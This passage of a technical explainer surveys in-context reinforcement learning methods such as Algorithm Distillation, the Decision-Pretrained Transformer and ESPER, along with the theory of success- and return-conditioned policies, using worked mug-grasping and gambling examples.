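3. On a new task, the history starts empty. The agent acts on the transformer's predictions, and the program adds each observation, action and reward to the input.

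The loss is that of behavior cloning, and nobody requests a high return.

Suppose the recorded learners typically shelved one mug out of ten on their first tray, two on the second and four on the third. Given a new history with two poor trays, an accurate model predicts somewhat better behavior on the third, with more of the actions that earned a reward and fewer of those that didn't. Acting on that prediction gets more mugs shelved, and once this result is in the history, the model predicts better behavior still on the next tray.

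In the main tests, the agent had to search for a hidden goal. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid, knows only its own position, and earns a reward on one unmarked square. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. In Watermaze, the agent sees camera images of a three-dimensional space and must find a hidden platform. The training data came from 2,000 learning histories for the grid tasks and 4,000 for Watermaze.

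The transformer learned to find new goals in all of these environments. Laskin and colleagues used RL², a network trained by reinforcement learning to earn reward over several episodes, as an approximate upper limit on performance. Algorithm Distillation matched RL²'s final performance on the grids and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. The transformer needed an input spanning two to four episodes to learn near-optimally, because a shorter input shows little improvement for it to continue.

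A control experiment isolated the effect of the learning histories by training the same transformer, with the same input length, only on expert episodes. Its returns stayed flat or fell in Watermaze and in both the standard and larger versions of Dark Room. An expert walks straight to the goal, so the data contained no examples of searching for one. When the input was filled with a half-trained agent's episodes, the expert-trained model kept playing at that agent's level, while Algorithm Distillation improved until its play was nearly optimal.

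### Learning faster than the source

Algorithm Distillation also needed fewer steps to learn than the algorithms it imitated, partly because the source algorithm for the grids ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience. Each copy therefore improved rapidly over its own steps, mostly because of the experience of the other 99. A model that imitates one copy's record improves at the same pace without the others.

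The speed can also be set by hand. Laskin and colleagues trained a single agent for 2,000 episodes on each task and kept every tenth episode. Returns rise ten times as fast in the resulting 200-episode histories, and the transformer trained on them learned much faster than the original agent. The source algorithms still reached slightly higher final returns, but they needed a separate network for every task.

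### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without using records of an agent learning. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a state and a set of interactions from the same task, and is trained to predict the best action in that state. The interactions can come from random actions. The designers know the training tasks, so they can supply the best actions as labels, but the model receives only the interactions and the state as input.

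Their simplest tasks were bandits, in which there is one state and each action, or arm, pays a random reward. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability that each arm is the best one:

P(a is best | D) = Σ P(task | D) × P(a is best | task),

where the sum runs over the training tasks. P(task | D) is the posterior, the probability of each task after seeing the data. Choosing arms with these probabilities is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and taking its best arm. Statisticians call this posterior sampling or, for bandits, Thompson sampling.

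A robot arm choosing between two grips is a bandit problem small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the training mugs came in two equally common kinds that look alike. Grip A succeeds on 80% of attempts with the first kind and 40% with the second, and grip B does the reverse. After each attempt, we multiply the weight of each kind by the probability of the observed result for that kind.

| Latest result | Weight of first kind | Weight of second kind | Probability of choosing A next |
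|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A succeeds | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 67% |
| A fails | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 40% |
| B succeeds | 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 | 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 25% |

After A's first success, the model still tries B a third of the time. This exploration comes from uncertainty in its predictions about which grip is best, even though nobody trained it to explore, and it stops as that uncertainty shrinks.

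The calculation treats only the results as evidence, which is correct if whoever collected D didn't know which kind of mug they had. If experts who did know had collected it, their choice of A would itself be evidence for the first kind. The proof that the model is equivalent to posterior sampling excludes such data and assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly.

In tasks with many steps, a posterior sampler keeps one guess about the task for a whole episode, but a model that predicts each action separately might move towards one possible goal and then turn towards another. In the proof, the model's input therefore also includes the states visited and actions taken so far in the episode. In the experiments, the input leaves these out, so the model only approximates posterior sampling.

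On five-armed bandits, the transformer matched Thompson sampling and UCB, a standard algorithm that favors arms it has tried less. In a 10 × 10 Dark Room with goals not used in training, Lee and colleagues gave it random interactions that had earned an average return of 1.1, and it achieved 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with random data because it had learned to improve on the behavior in its input, not to switch directly to the best behavior. The transformer did about as well when it was trained to predict the actions of PPO-trained agents instead of optimal actions.

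### What the theory guarantees

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyzed both methods together. They proved that the trained model imitates a target algorithm, which is the source algorithm in Algorithm Distillation and Thompson sampling in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the gap in total reward between model and target is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

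c × T² × √R × (√(log(N × T/δ)/n) + √ε).

Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of training histories, N measures the size of the class of models, and c is a constant. The term ε measures how closely the best model in the class can match the target. Halving the part that depends on n takes about four times as many histories.

R measures how differently the target and the data collector behave. In Algorithm Distillation they are the same, so R is 1. Otherwise R can be enormous. If the collector picks between two arms at random and the target's choices are deterministic, R doubles with every step and reaches 1,024 after ten. A model can therefore learn Thompson sampling from randomly collected data in principle, but the bound may require a huge number of histories.

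Lin and colleagues also showed that transformers can carry out several good learning algorithms. They constructed a transformer for one of these, UCB-VI, which plans with estimated values and a bonus for uncertainty. The transformer has 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, or 48 layers for episodes of 20 steps.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the best-fitting model in the class and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It implies that Algorithm Distillation reproduces the weaknesses of a poor source algorithm, however many histories it trains on. The faster learning described above is consistent with this, because thinning the histories changes the algorithm the model imitates.

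### Histories made from noise

Collecting real learning histories can mean training thousands of agents. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) instead creates artificial histories from a single demonstrator per task. At each step, the demonstrator takes a random action with probability ε and its own action otherwise. ε falls from 1 to 0 over the history, so the record looks like that of an agent improving from random to skilled behavior. Transformers trained on these records learned to find unseen goals in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

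The method also worked when the noise never disappeared, which left even the best recorded behavior mediocre.

| Environment | Best behavior in the data | Transformer after learning in context |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The transformer probably continued the trend of fading noise past the point where the data stopped. But it still needed examples of every part of the task. In Key-to-Door, it somewhat outperformed a demonstrator that reached 30% of optimal performance. When the demonstrator reached only 15%, the transformer learned to fetch the key but not to find the door, which the data rarely showed.

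The pace of improvement also mattered. Zisman and colleagues got the best results when the noise faded over 2,000 episodes. When it faded within 200 episodes, the records contained too little exploration, and when it took 10,000, the improvement was probably too gradual to show up within the transformer's input.

### More tasks and larger models

Grid worlds differ only in where the goal is. *Vintix* (2025) extended Algorithm Distillation to several domains of robotics and control. It did well on its training tasks but poorly on new ones. Its successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), switched to predicting the best action. That model has 928 million parameters and trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, heating control and robot hands. The researchers held out another 46 tasks.

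For each new task, the model received 2,500 recorded steps from a skilled demonstrator. A score of 100% means it matched the demonstrator's performance. It scored 102% in driving and between 78% and 100% in three energy and control domains. On new Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects, it scored 63% higher than the first Vintix.

Starting with an empty history is a better test of learning by trial and error. The model did about as well without demonstrations as with them in eight of the ten domains, but did worse on the new Meta-World tasks and on two-handed manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting what they know but still limited at exploring. The model also needs separate input and output networks for each group of tasks, so it can't yet control a robot with a different set of sensors and joints.

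*METTA* (2026), whose method also adapts to new tasks using experience stored in memory, reports stronger results on Meta-World. The method beat other methods' success rates by up to about 40% on types of task not seen in training.

### Language models with rewards in the prompt

A language model can receive rewards as text, such as a list of past choices and the reward for each. Its training data contained few complete learning histories of the kind described above, so there is less reason to expect good exploration. Two 2024 studies, by Krishnamurthy et al. and Monea et al., tested this on bandits. Monea et al. found that language models learned more slowly when the options had no meaningful names.

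Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, showed that labels can also prevent learning. Their task was recommending clothes, set up as a bandit with three arms that always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once reveals the best. They changed only the arms' labels, and the meaningful labels were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the table, 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

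| Model | Random characters | Correct labels | "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1, which ignores labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the labels swapped, OLMo chose the worst arm every time. A reward of 25 is positive, and nothing in the history showed that another arm gave more. Making all the rewards negative led to much more exploration, even though the differences between the arms stayed the same. The models' choices apparently depended on whether a reward looked good on its own, not on how it compared with the alternatives.

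Gemini usually explored, but clothing descriptions that suggested the wrong choice raised its score to 0.56. Warning the models about misleading labels and telling them to explore made them try more arms. That usually helped when the labels were misleading and hurt when they were accurate. Each condition had only ten runs, and all three models are small or inexpensive by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

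Training can supply the missing skill. *LatentGym* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B worked through sequences of ten tasks that shared a hidden property, so earlier tasks held clues to later ones. Reinforcement learning on single tasks improved the model's basic ability, but the model adapted across tasks only after training on whole sequences. A model trained on a mixture of environments earned 19% more reward on average than models trained on a single environment each. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies similar training to games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests the model on Mastermind and mazes, where strategies from the training games are of little use.

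Another solution is to leave exploration to a conventional bandit algorithm and use the language model for its knowledge of the options. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reviews this combination.

### Learning a task or recognizing it

A skeptic could argue that none of these models learns anything from its history, because the weights already store a solution to every training task and the history only identifies which one to use. The formula for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer can be read this way, since it sums over training tasks.

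The two readings predict different behavior on a task outside the training set. Suppose the robot arm meets a slippery third kind of mug, on which grip A succeeds 10% of the time and grip B 30%. A learner that counts successes will settle on B. A model that can only infer which of the first two kinds it has will treat each failure with B as evidence for the first kind and return to A. Each failure with A then makes it switch back to B. With the numbers above, it would keep choosing A about 38% of the time, however long its history grew.

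The number of training tasks affects whether a model learns to improve on new ones. Laskin and colleagues trained separate models on different numbers of Key-to-Door tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best. The successful models must have learned something more general than a list of solutions, although a new goal in a familiar grid differs only modestly from the training data.

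Another experiment trained models on bandits where the rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time, then tested them with the pattern reversed. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² failed. This is some evidence that Algorithm Distillation wasn't simply recognizing common training tasks, but the other 5% of the training data had included some rewarding even-numbered arms.

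Good results on a new task can also come mostly from what a transformer learned in training. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer that often went straight to a reward after finding it once and beat Q-learning given the same data. The paper attributes this advantage to what the transformer had learned about such tasks in training. On training tasks in four domains, Vintix II nearly matched its demonstrators from the first episode, before it could have learned much from its history.

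Unbalanced training tasks can remove the incentive to use the history. If action 1 is right in 90% of tasks, a model can earn 90% of the available reward by always choosing it. *Connect the Dots* (2026) proves that, in a two-action case, reinforcement learning produces a policy that responds to context if the tasks are balanced enough, and a fixed preference for one action otherwise.

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two mechanisms most clearly, using models that predict an environment instead of acting in it. It derives an error bound for each mechanism. If a model recognizes environments, some error remains in a new one however long the history, because even the closest stored environment is not an exact match. If it learns the environment from the history, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the history, but complex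 environments need long histories.

They then trained the same network on either 128 or 32,000 mazes, with the same total number of images. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the next image (higher is better).

| Training data | New maze, after 1 step | New maze, after 1,000 steps | New maze, after 10,000 steps | Training maze, after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes | 17.54 | 21.54 | 21.52 | 26.00 |
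| 32,000 mazes | 16.37 | 24.66 | 24.65 | 25.05 |

The model trained on 128 mazes was better in those mazes but much worse in new ones, as one would expect if it was recognizing mazes it had seen. The model trained on 32,000 mazes started out less accurate but gained more from its history, and it was almost equally accurate in new and familiar mazes. Wang and colleagues also shuffled 20% or 50% of the images in the history while leaving the actions in place. This hurt the 32,000-maze model more, because it relied on the history for the layout, while the 128-maze model could use mazes stored in its weights.

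## What optimization problem conditioning on success solves

Apart from the in-context learners, most of the systems described so far aim for the success-conditioned policy π₊ or something close to it. This policy is not always optimal. The conditioned mug controller, for example, chooses the better grip only 60% of the time, although the abstract of the original Decision Transformer paper informally described the model's outputs as optimal actions. Russo proved that π₊ exactly solves the optimization problem of improving as much as possible without moving too far from the recorded behavior.

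### Improvement within a limit

A new policy takes the agent to different states, so its success rate is hard to calculate from old records. A common shortcut is the first-order improvement, which keeps the old policy's state visits and advantages and changes only the action probabilities:

L(π) = Σₛ d₀(s) × Σₐ π(a|s) × advantage(s,a).

Here d₀(s) is the average number of visits to state s per episode under π₀. The estimate is accurate for small changes to the policy but can be badly wrong for large ones. Trust-region methods, such as TRPO and its approximation PPO, therefore limit how much each update can change it.

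Russo's theorem measures the move by the chi-squared distance between the new and old action probabilities in a state:

χ²(π, π₀) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) × (π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1)².

The size of the limit depends on a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s,a) / V(s))²,

where the standard deviation is taken over actions drawn from π₀. Action-influence is high if the old controllers varied their actions and the choice made a large difference to the chance of success. It is zero if they always did the same thing, or if everything they tried worked equally well.

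The theorem compares all policies π that satisfy

Σₛ d₊(s) × χ²(π, π₀) ≤ Σₛ d₊(s) × I(s),

where d₊(s) is the average number of visits to s in *successful* episodes. Among these policies, π₊ has the largest first-order improvement. In TRPO an engineer chooses the limit, but here the data determine it.

To prove this, let u be the relative change in an action's probability, π/π₀ − 1, and let v be its advantage divided by the state's value V. Up to a constant factor, the first-order improvement is the average of u × v, and the limit keeps the average of u² at or below the average of v². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product is largest when u = v. This gives π = π₀ × (1 + advantage / V), the reweighting formula from the first section.

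The theorem is more informative than the claim that almost any policy is the best one under some suitably chosen limit, because trust-region methods already use the same objective and the proof also gives an exact measure of the improvement.

### The two grips again

In every state, three quantities are equal: the relative improvement (the average advantage under π₊, divided by the state's value), the chi-squared distance the policy moves, and the action-influence. In the mug example, all three equal 1.

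| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.20 | 1 |
| Policy change | 0.8 × (0.4/0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.6/0.2 − 1)² = 0.2 + 0.8 | 1 |
| Action-influence | [0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)²] / 0.20² = 0.04 / 0.04 | 1 |

Always choosing the handle grip would be a move of 4, well outside the limit.

When an episode involves several decisions, the true improvement can be larger than the first-order figure because the policy also makes better decisions later on. Russo proved that each state's value rises by at least the proportion I(s), so exact success conditioning never makes the policy worse.

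But conditioning may hardly improve the policy. In Russo's example of a near-tie, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the behavior policy chooses each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The best policy would reach 50.5%, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001. With enough data, a learner that compared the two success rates would easily find the better action.

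When exact success conditioning fails, it barely changes the policy, unlike a Q-learner that overestimates a bad action and then takes it every time. An engineer can detect this small change by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities at states from held-out successful episodes, without running the new policy. For example, if fine-tuning a language model on its correct answers barely changes its next-word probabilities, the theory predicts little first-order gain. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large-scale training.

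The chi-squared limit is especially strict about rare actions. Moving to a policy that always takes one action costs 1/π₀(a) − 1, which is about 1 for an action with an old probability of 49%, but 49 for one with an old probability of 2%. Some other trust-region methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

KL(π, π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) × log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)).

If the old controllers took an action once in 10,000 attempts, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows the new controller to take it up to about 1% of the time, and a KL limit of 1 allows about 16%. For an action they took once in a million attempts, the figures are 0.1% and about 10%.

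### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to episodes that end in success or failure and a model that reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly. If several controllers produced the data, the state may have to include the history.

A trained network only approximates π₊. Russo proved that if the network's average prediction loss per successful episode exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from π₊'s by at most √(MΔ/2). The factor M depends on how much the states π₊ visits differ from those in the recorded successes. They can differ because some recorded successes involved lucky events that π₊ can't reproduce. In a deterministic environment M is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

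Text generation is deterministic in this sense, because each chosen word is always added to the text. If a fixed test decides whether an answer is correct, exact conditioning on success would produce only correct answers. The mug controller, by contrast, reaches just 40% because even a good grip sometimes fails.

To handle graded returns, Russo scales them to between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An episode that puts three of a tray's five mugs on the shelf is labeled a success 60% of the time. The average label then equals the average scaled return, so the guarantee of improvement still holds. Labeling every episode above some threshold as a success gives no such guarantee.

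### Reward maximization as Bayesian updating

Developers of language models often maximize reward minus a penalty for leaving the original model:

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

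where x is a complete text, r(x) is its reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, rewrites the objective as a constant minus β × KL(π, π*). That is largest when π equals π*.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, or a few texts tied for the highest score, even if the reward were perfect. Korbak and colleagues therefore argue that the penalty is essential to keeping a language model's outputs fluent and varied.

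The two formulas multiply π₀ by different weights. In the mug example, conditioning on success multiplies the odds of the handle grip by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the reward is each grip's success rate, the KL formula multiplies them by exp(0.5/β), which raises the handle grip's probability from 20% to 40% when β is 0.5, and to 97% when β is 0.1. By lowering β, an engineer can make the KL policy favor the better of two nearly tied actions as strongly as desired, whereas success conditioning has no such setting.

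Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives exponential weights from conditioning itself. He makes much the same assumption as in Diffuser, that each step is "optimal" with probability exp(reward), where rewards are zero or negative. Conditioning on every step being optimal then multiplies each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its return.

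This way of defining success matters when outcomes are random. Suppose carrying a mug slowly always loses 2 points, while sliding it along a ledge loses nothing half the time and 5 points the other half. Sliding is worse on average, losing 2.5 points. But the chance of an "optimal" label is exp(−2) = 0.14 for carrying and (1 + exp(−5))/2 = 0.50 for sliding, so conditioning favors sliding by almost four to one. With Russo's labels, the chances are 0.6 for carrying and 0.5 for sliding, so conditioning favors carrying.

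Levine describes this risk-seeking as a defect of exact inference in random environments. The remedy is to keep the environment's probabilities fixed and adjust only the policy, so that conditioning on success can't make lucky outcomes more likely. This again leads to maximizing expected reward with a KL penalty. In a deterministic environment, the two approaches agree.

### Conditioning more than once

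An engineer can run the conditioned policy, record new episodes and condition on success again. In the mug example, 90% of the second round's successes use the handle grip, since 0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9. Each round multiplies the odds of that grip by 6:

| Round | Probability of the handle grip | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old controllers | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% |
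| 3 | 98% | 59% |

In the near-tie, each round multiplies the odds by only 1.02, so it takes 230 rounds for the better action to reach 99%.

Repetition also helps when an action looks bad only because the old controllers followed it with bad ones. Suppose they chose each grip half the time. Gripping from above succeeded in 40% of attempts. The handle grip succeeded whenever they then carried the mug slowly and failed otherwise, and they carried it slowly only 20% of the time. The first round of conditioning lowers the handle grip's probability from 50% to 33%, but it also makes the arm always carry the mug slowly after that grip. The handle grip then succeeds every time, so the next three rounds raise its probability to 56%, 76% and 89%.

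Suppose the engineer repeats this process, but takes only one gradient step towards imitating the successes before collecting fresh episodes. Russo showed that this is REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method for optimizing policies, except that each step is divided by the current success rate. REINFORCE weights each episode's gradient by its return, so failures, which have a return of 0, contribute nothing. If the engineer instead takes many steps on the same data, the mug policy approaches gripping the handle 60% of the time and stops there. This makes more use of expensive robot time, but each batch of data allows only one round of improvement.

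Several proofs show that repeating the update exactly leads to the best policy, even in random environments. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) studies an older method that weights each cloned action by the return that followed. Its update is also π × Q / V. The paper proves convergence when all rewards are positive and the initial policy gives every action some probability.

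In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proved this convergence for episodes of fixed length with a single success-or-failure reward at the end. For one decision, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π₀(a) × P(success | a)ᵏ, so probability concentrates on the best actions as k grows. For longer episodes, the proof works backwards from the last decision, which converges first because earlier choices don't affect which action is best in a given final state. Once behavior at the last decision has settled, the decision before it converges too, and so on back to the start. The initial policy must again give every action some probability.

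Russo had listed convergence as an open problem. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* proves it for a broader class of problems, with explicit rates. If π₀ never takes some action, the limit is the best policy that avoids it. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining gap to the best policy. For longer problems with discounted rewards, the bound grows as (1/ε)ᵖ, and p can be arbitrarily large. If p is 2, a gap ten times smaller requires up to a hundred times as many rounds. These are worst-case bounds. Standard dynamic programming needs only about log(1/ε) rounds. The paper presents the slow pace as partly an advantage, because gradual changes keep learning stable.

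These results all assume exact probabilities. With a finite number of episodes, a good but rare action may not appear among a round's successes. A policy that imitated those successes exactly would then give the action probability zero, and no later round could restore it. Russo names this lack of forced exploration as the main obstacle to repeated conditioning.

### Why relabeled goals can prevent convergence

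These proofs assume that the definition of success stays fixed. But relabeling episodes for many goals can make an agent worse, as the counter-sliding example in the section on upside-down reinforcement learning showed. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) tested essentially the same problem while varying α, the probability that the right action for a goal reaches it. When they started with the best policy, the agent chose the right action with probability α after one round of relabeling, and later rounds didn't change that.

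Its success rate is then α² + (1 − α)², because it occasionally reaches the goal with the wrong action:

| α | Success rate of the best policy | Success rate after relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98.0% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Here "diverge" means moving away from the best policy and settling on a worse one. They also proved that the method can't converge to the best policy if, with one step left, two goals require different actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

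The convergence proofs remain valid because they cover methods that start each round from the policy the previous round produced. Relabeling goes back to the average over all goals each round, so a single reweighting has to turn that average into the optimal policy. This works in a deterministic environment, where the wrong action never reaches the goal and so gets zero weight. In this problem, randomness and relabeling prevent convergence only in combination.

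Many simulated robots are nearly deterministic, which may explain why relabeling often works well in practice. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved that the agent's behavior is close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. When the procedure is repeated indefinitely, their proof requires extra conditions, such as a unique best policy in the deterministic version of the environment. They removed those conditions for a variant that mixes some random action into every update. This variant closely approximates Online Decision Transformers, which are Decision Transformers that continue training on new episodes. In more random environments, the method can be unstable. They found one such environment in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the agent's success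 rate jump.

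## When a high return was luck

The guarantee that exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse applies when each episode either succeeds or fails. But an engineer usually gives a Decision Transformer a target return, and the highest returns in the data may have come from lucky gambles. As Russo notes, imitating the actions in those episodes can't reproduce the luck behind their returns.

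### A gamble with a high payout

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with one decision and a small probability ε, set here to 0.1. A safe action always returns 0.9. A gamble returns 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.1. The old controllers chose each action half the time and averaged 0.5.

Suppose an engineer requests a return of 1, the highest in the data. The safe action never pays exactly 1, so every episode with that return was a gamble. The reweighting formula gives

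π(safe | return = 1) = 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0.

The model therefore always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, a fifth of what the old controllers earned. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. The formula weights each action by how often the requested return followed, regardless of the action's average return. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes this as favoring actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high expectation.

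If the engineer requests 0.9 instead, the same model always takes the safe action. But the engineer has to know that 0.9 is the best return the agent can get reliably, and the recorded returns alone don't show which ones were reliable.

### When the label and the aim disagree

This example is consistent with Russo's guarantee. Requesting a return of exactly 1 treats 0.9 as a failure, and by that standard conditioning raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%. But the engineer wanted a high average return.

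With Russo's faithful label, which counts an episode as a success with probability equal to its return, the model would choose the safe action 90% of the time and earn 0.82. Russo proved a formula for comparing any other label with the faithful one:

gain with other label / gain with faithful label = √(I_other / I_faithful) × correlation.

The gain is the first-order improvement in the true objective at a given state, and I is the action-influence under each label. The correlation measures whether the two labels favor the same actions. In the gambling example they favor opposite actions, so the correlation is −1. The action-influence is 1 for "exactly 1" and 0.64 for the faithful label, so the ratio of their gains is −1.25. To first order, conditioning on the faithful label raises the true objective by 0.32, and conditioning on "exactly 1" lowers it by 0.40.

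Other labels can also do better than the faithful one. In another of Russo's examples, the behavior policy chooses at random among 100 actions. Of these, 99 average 0.5, with results mostly near 0 or 1, and the other averages 0.9 with little variation. Counting returns above a moderately high threshold as successes improved the policy much more than the faithful label did, because the good action usually exceeded the threshold and the others usually didn't. At higher thresholds, the volatile actions succeeded more often than the good one, and conditioning on success made the policy worse than random choice. The loss could be at most 0.004, since random choice averages 0.504 and no policy can average less than 0.5.

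### What the optimality theorem requires

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behavior policy achieves the requested return with probability at least α.
2. **Near-determinism.** After any action in any state, the reward and next state match a fixed prediction except with probability at most ε.
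3. **Consistent targets.** After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps, then

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The factor H² arises because a surprise can happen at any of H steps and can affect the reward at up to H steps. The 1/α appears because surprises can be more common among episodes that reach a rare return than among all episodes. If 1% of all episodes contain a surprise and only 2% reach the target, up to half of those that reach it may have done so by luck.

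With ten steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.12, which is small compared with a maximum return of 10. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 12, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

Making the environment more predictable doesn't help if the requested return becomes rarer at the same rate. In the gambling example, α is ε/2, so ε/α is always 2. With ε = 0.001, the gamble almost never succeeds, but a model conditioned on a return of 1 still always chooses it.

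In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero. The model then finds the best policy, provided the engineer requests the best achievable return from each starting state and the data contain that return. The starting state can still be random. For example, a mug can begin anywhere on the tray because the model receives its position before acting, but the engineer has to set a target return that suits each position.

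### When no target is right

In another of the paper's examples, the only returns are 0 and 1, so there is no safe middle value to request. With ε = 0.1, the better action gives a return of 1 in 90% of attempts, and the worse action does so in 10%. The old controllers chose the better action only 10% of the time.

| Policy | Chooses the better action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Old controllers | 10% | 0.18 |
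| Conditioned on a return of 0 | 1% | 0.11 |
| Conditioned on a return of 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.90 |

Half of the successes came from the worse action, which rarely succeeded but was tried nine times as often. This luck makes the improvement smaller, but conditioning on a return of 1 still nearly triples the average return. We would expect an improvement from Russo's theorem because the label here measures what we want to increase.

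### Conditioning on an average

*You Can't Count on Luck* contains a more general result about which outcomes an engineer can safely request. A perfectly trained model that sees the whole history achieves a requested outcome every time if and only if

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, outcome)

throughout the episode. In other words, learning the outcome must not change the odds of anything the environment does. A return of 1 in the gambling example fails this test, since it raises the chance that the gamble paid from 10% to 100%.

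The paper's method, ESPER, replaces the return with a number that comes closer to passing:

1. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. It trains to make the cluster useful for predicting the agent's actions but useless to a second network that predicts the environment's next state.
2. Another network learns the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy trains like a Decision Transformer, with this average in place of the return.

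In the gambling example, ideal clusters would separate the safe episodes, which average 0.9, from the gambles, which average 0.1. Each episode would be labeled with its cluster's average, so even a gamble that returned 1 would be labeled 0.1. An engineer who requested the highest label would get the safe action.

The researchers tested ESPER on three games. In their own gambling task, one action always returns 1, while another returns 1 half the time but averages -2.5. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half the data came from a strong player and half from one that only dropped pieces in that column. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The best possible average return is 1 in each game.

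| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages of three runs, with the target return tuned for the two conditioned methods. The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful, because according to the paper's discussion return conditioning scored no more than 0.2 on that game, and a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. ESPER scored 0.99 with either type of network. In one test, increasing the data from 5% of the dataset to all 5 million steps did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested values.

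In a deterministic environment, the next state is predictable, so each trajectory can have its own cluster and ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning. ESPER averaged 64.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 62.7 for the Decision Transformer. But it needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the settings and the clusters it happens to find.

### Keeping chance out of the condition

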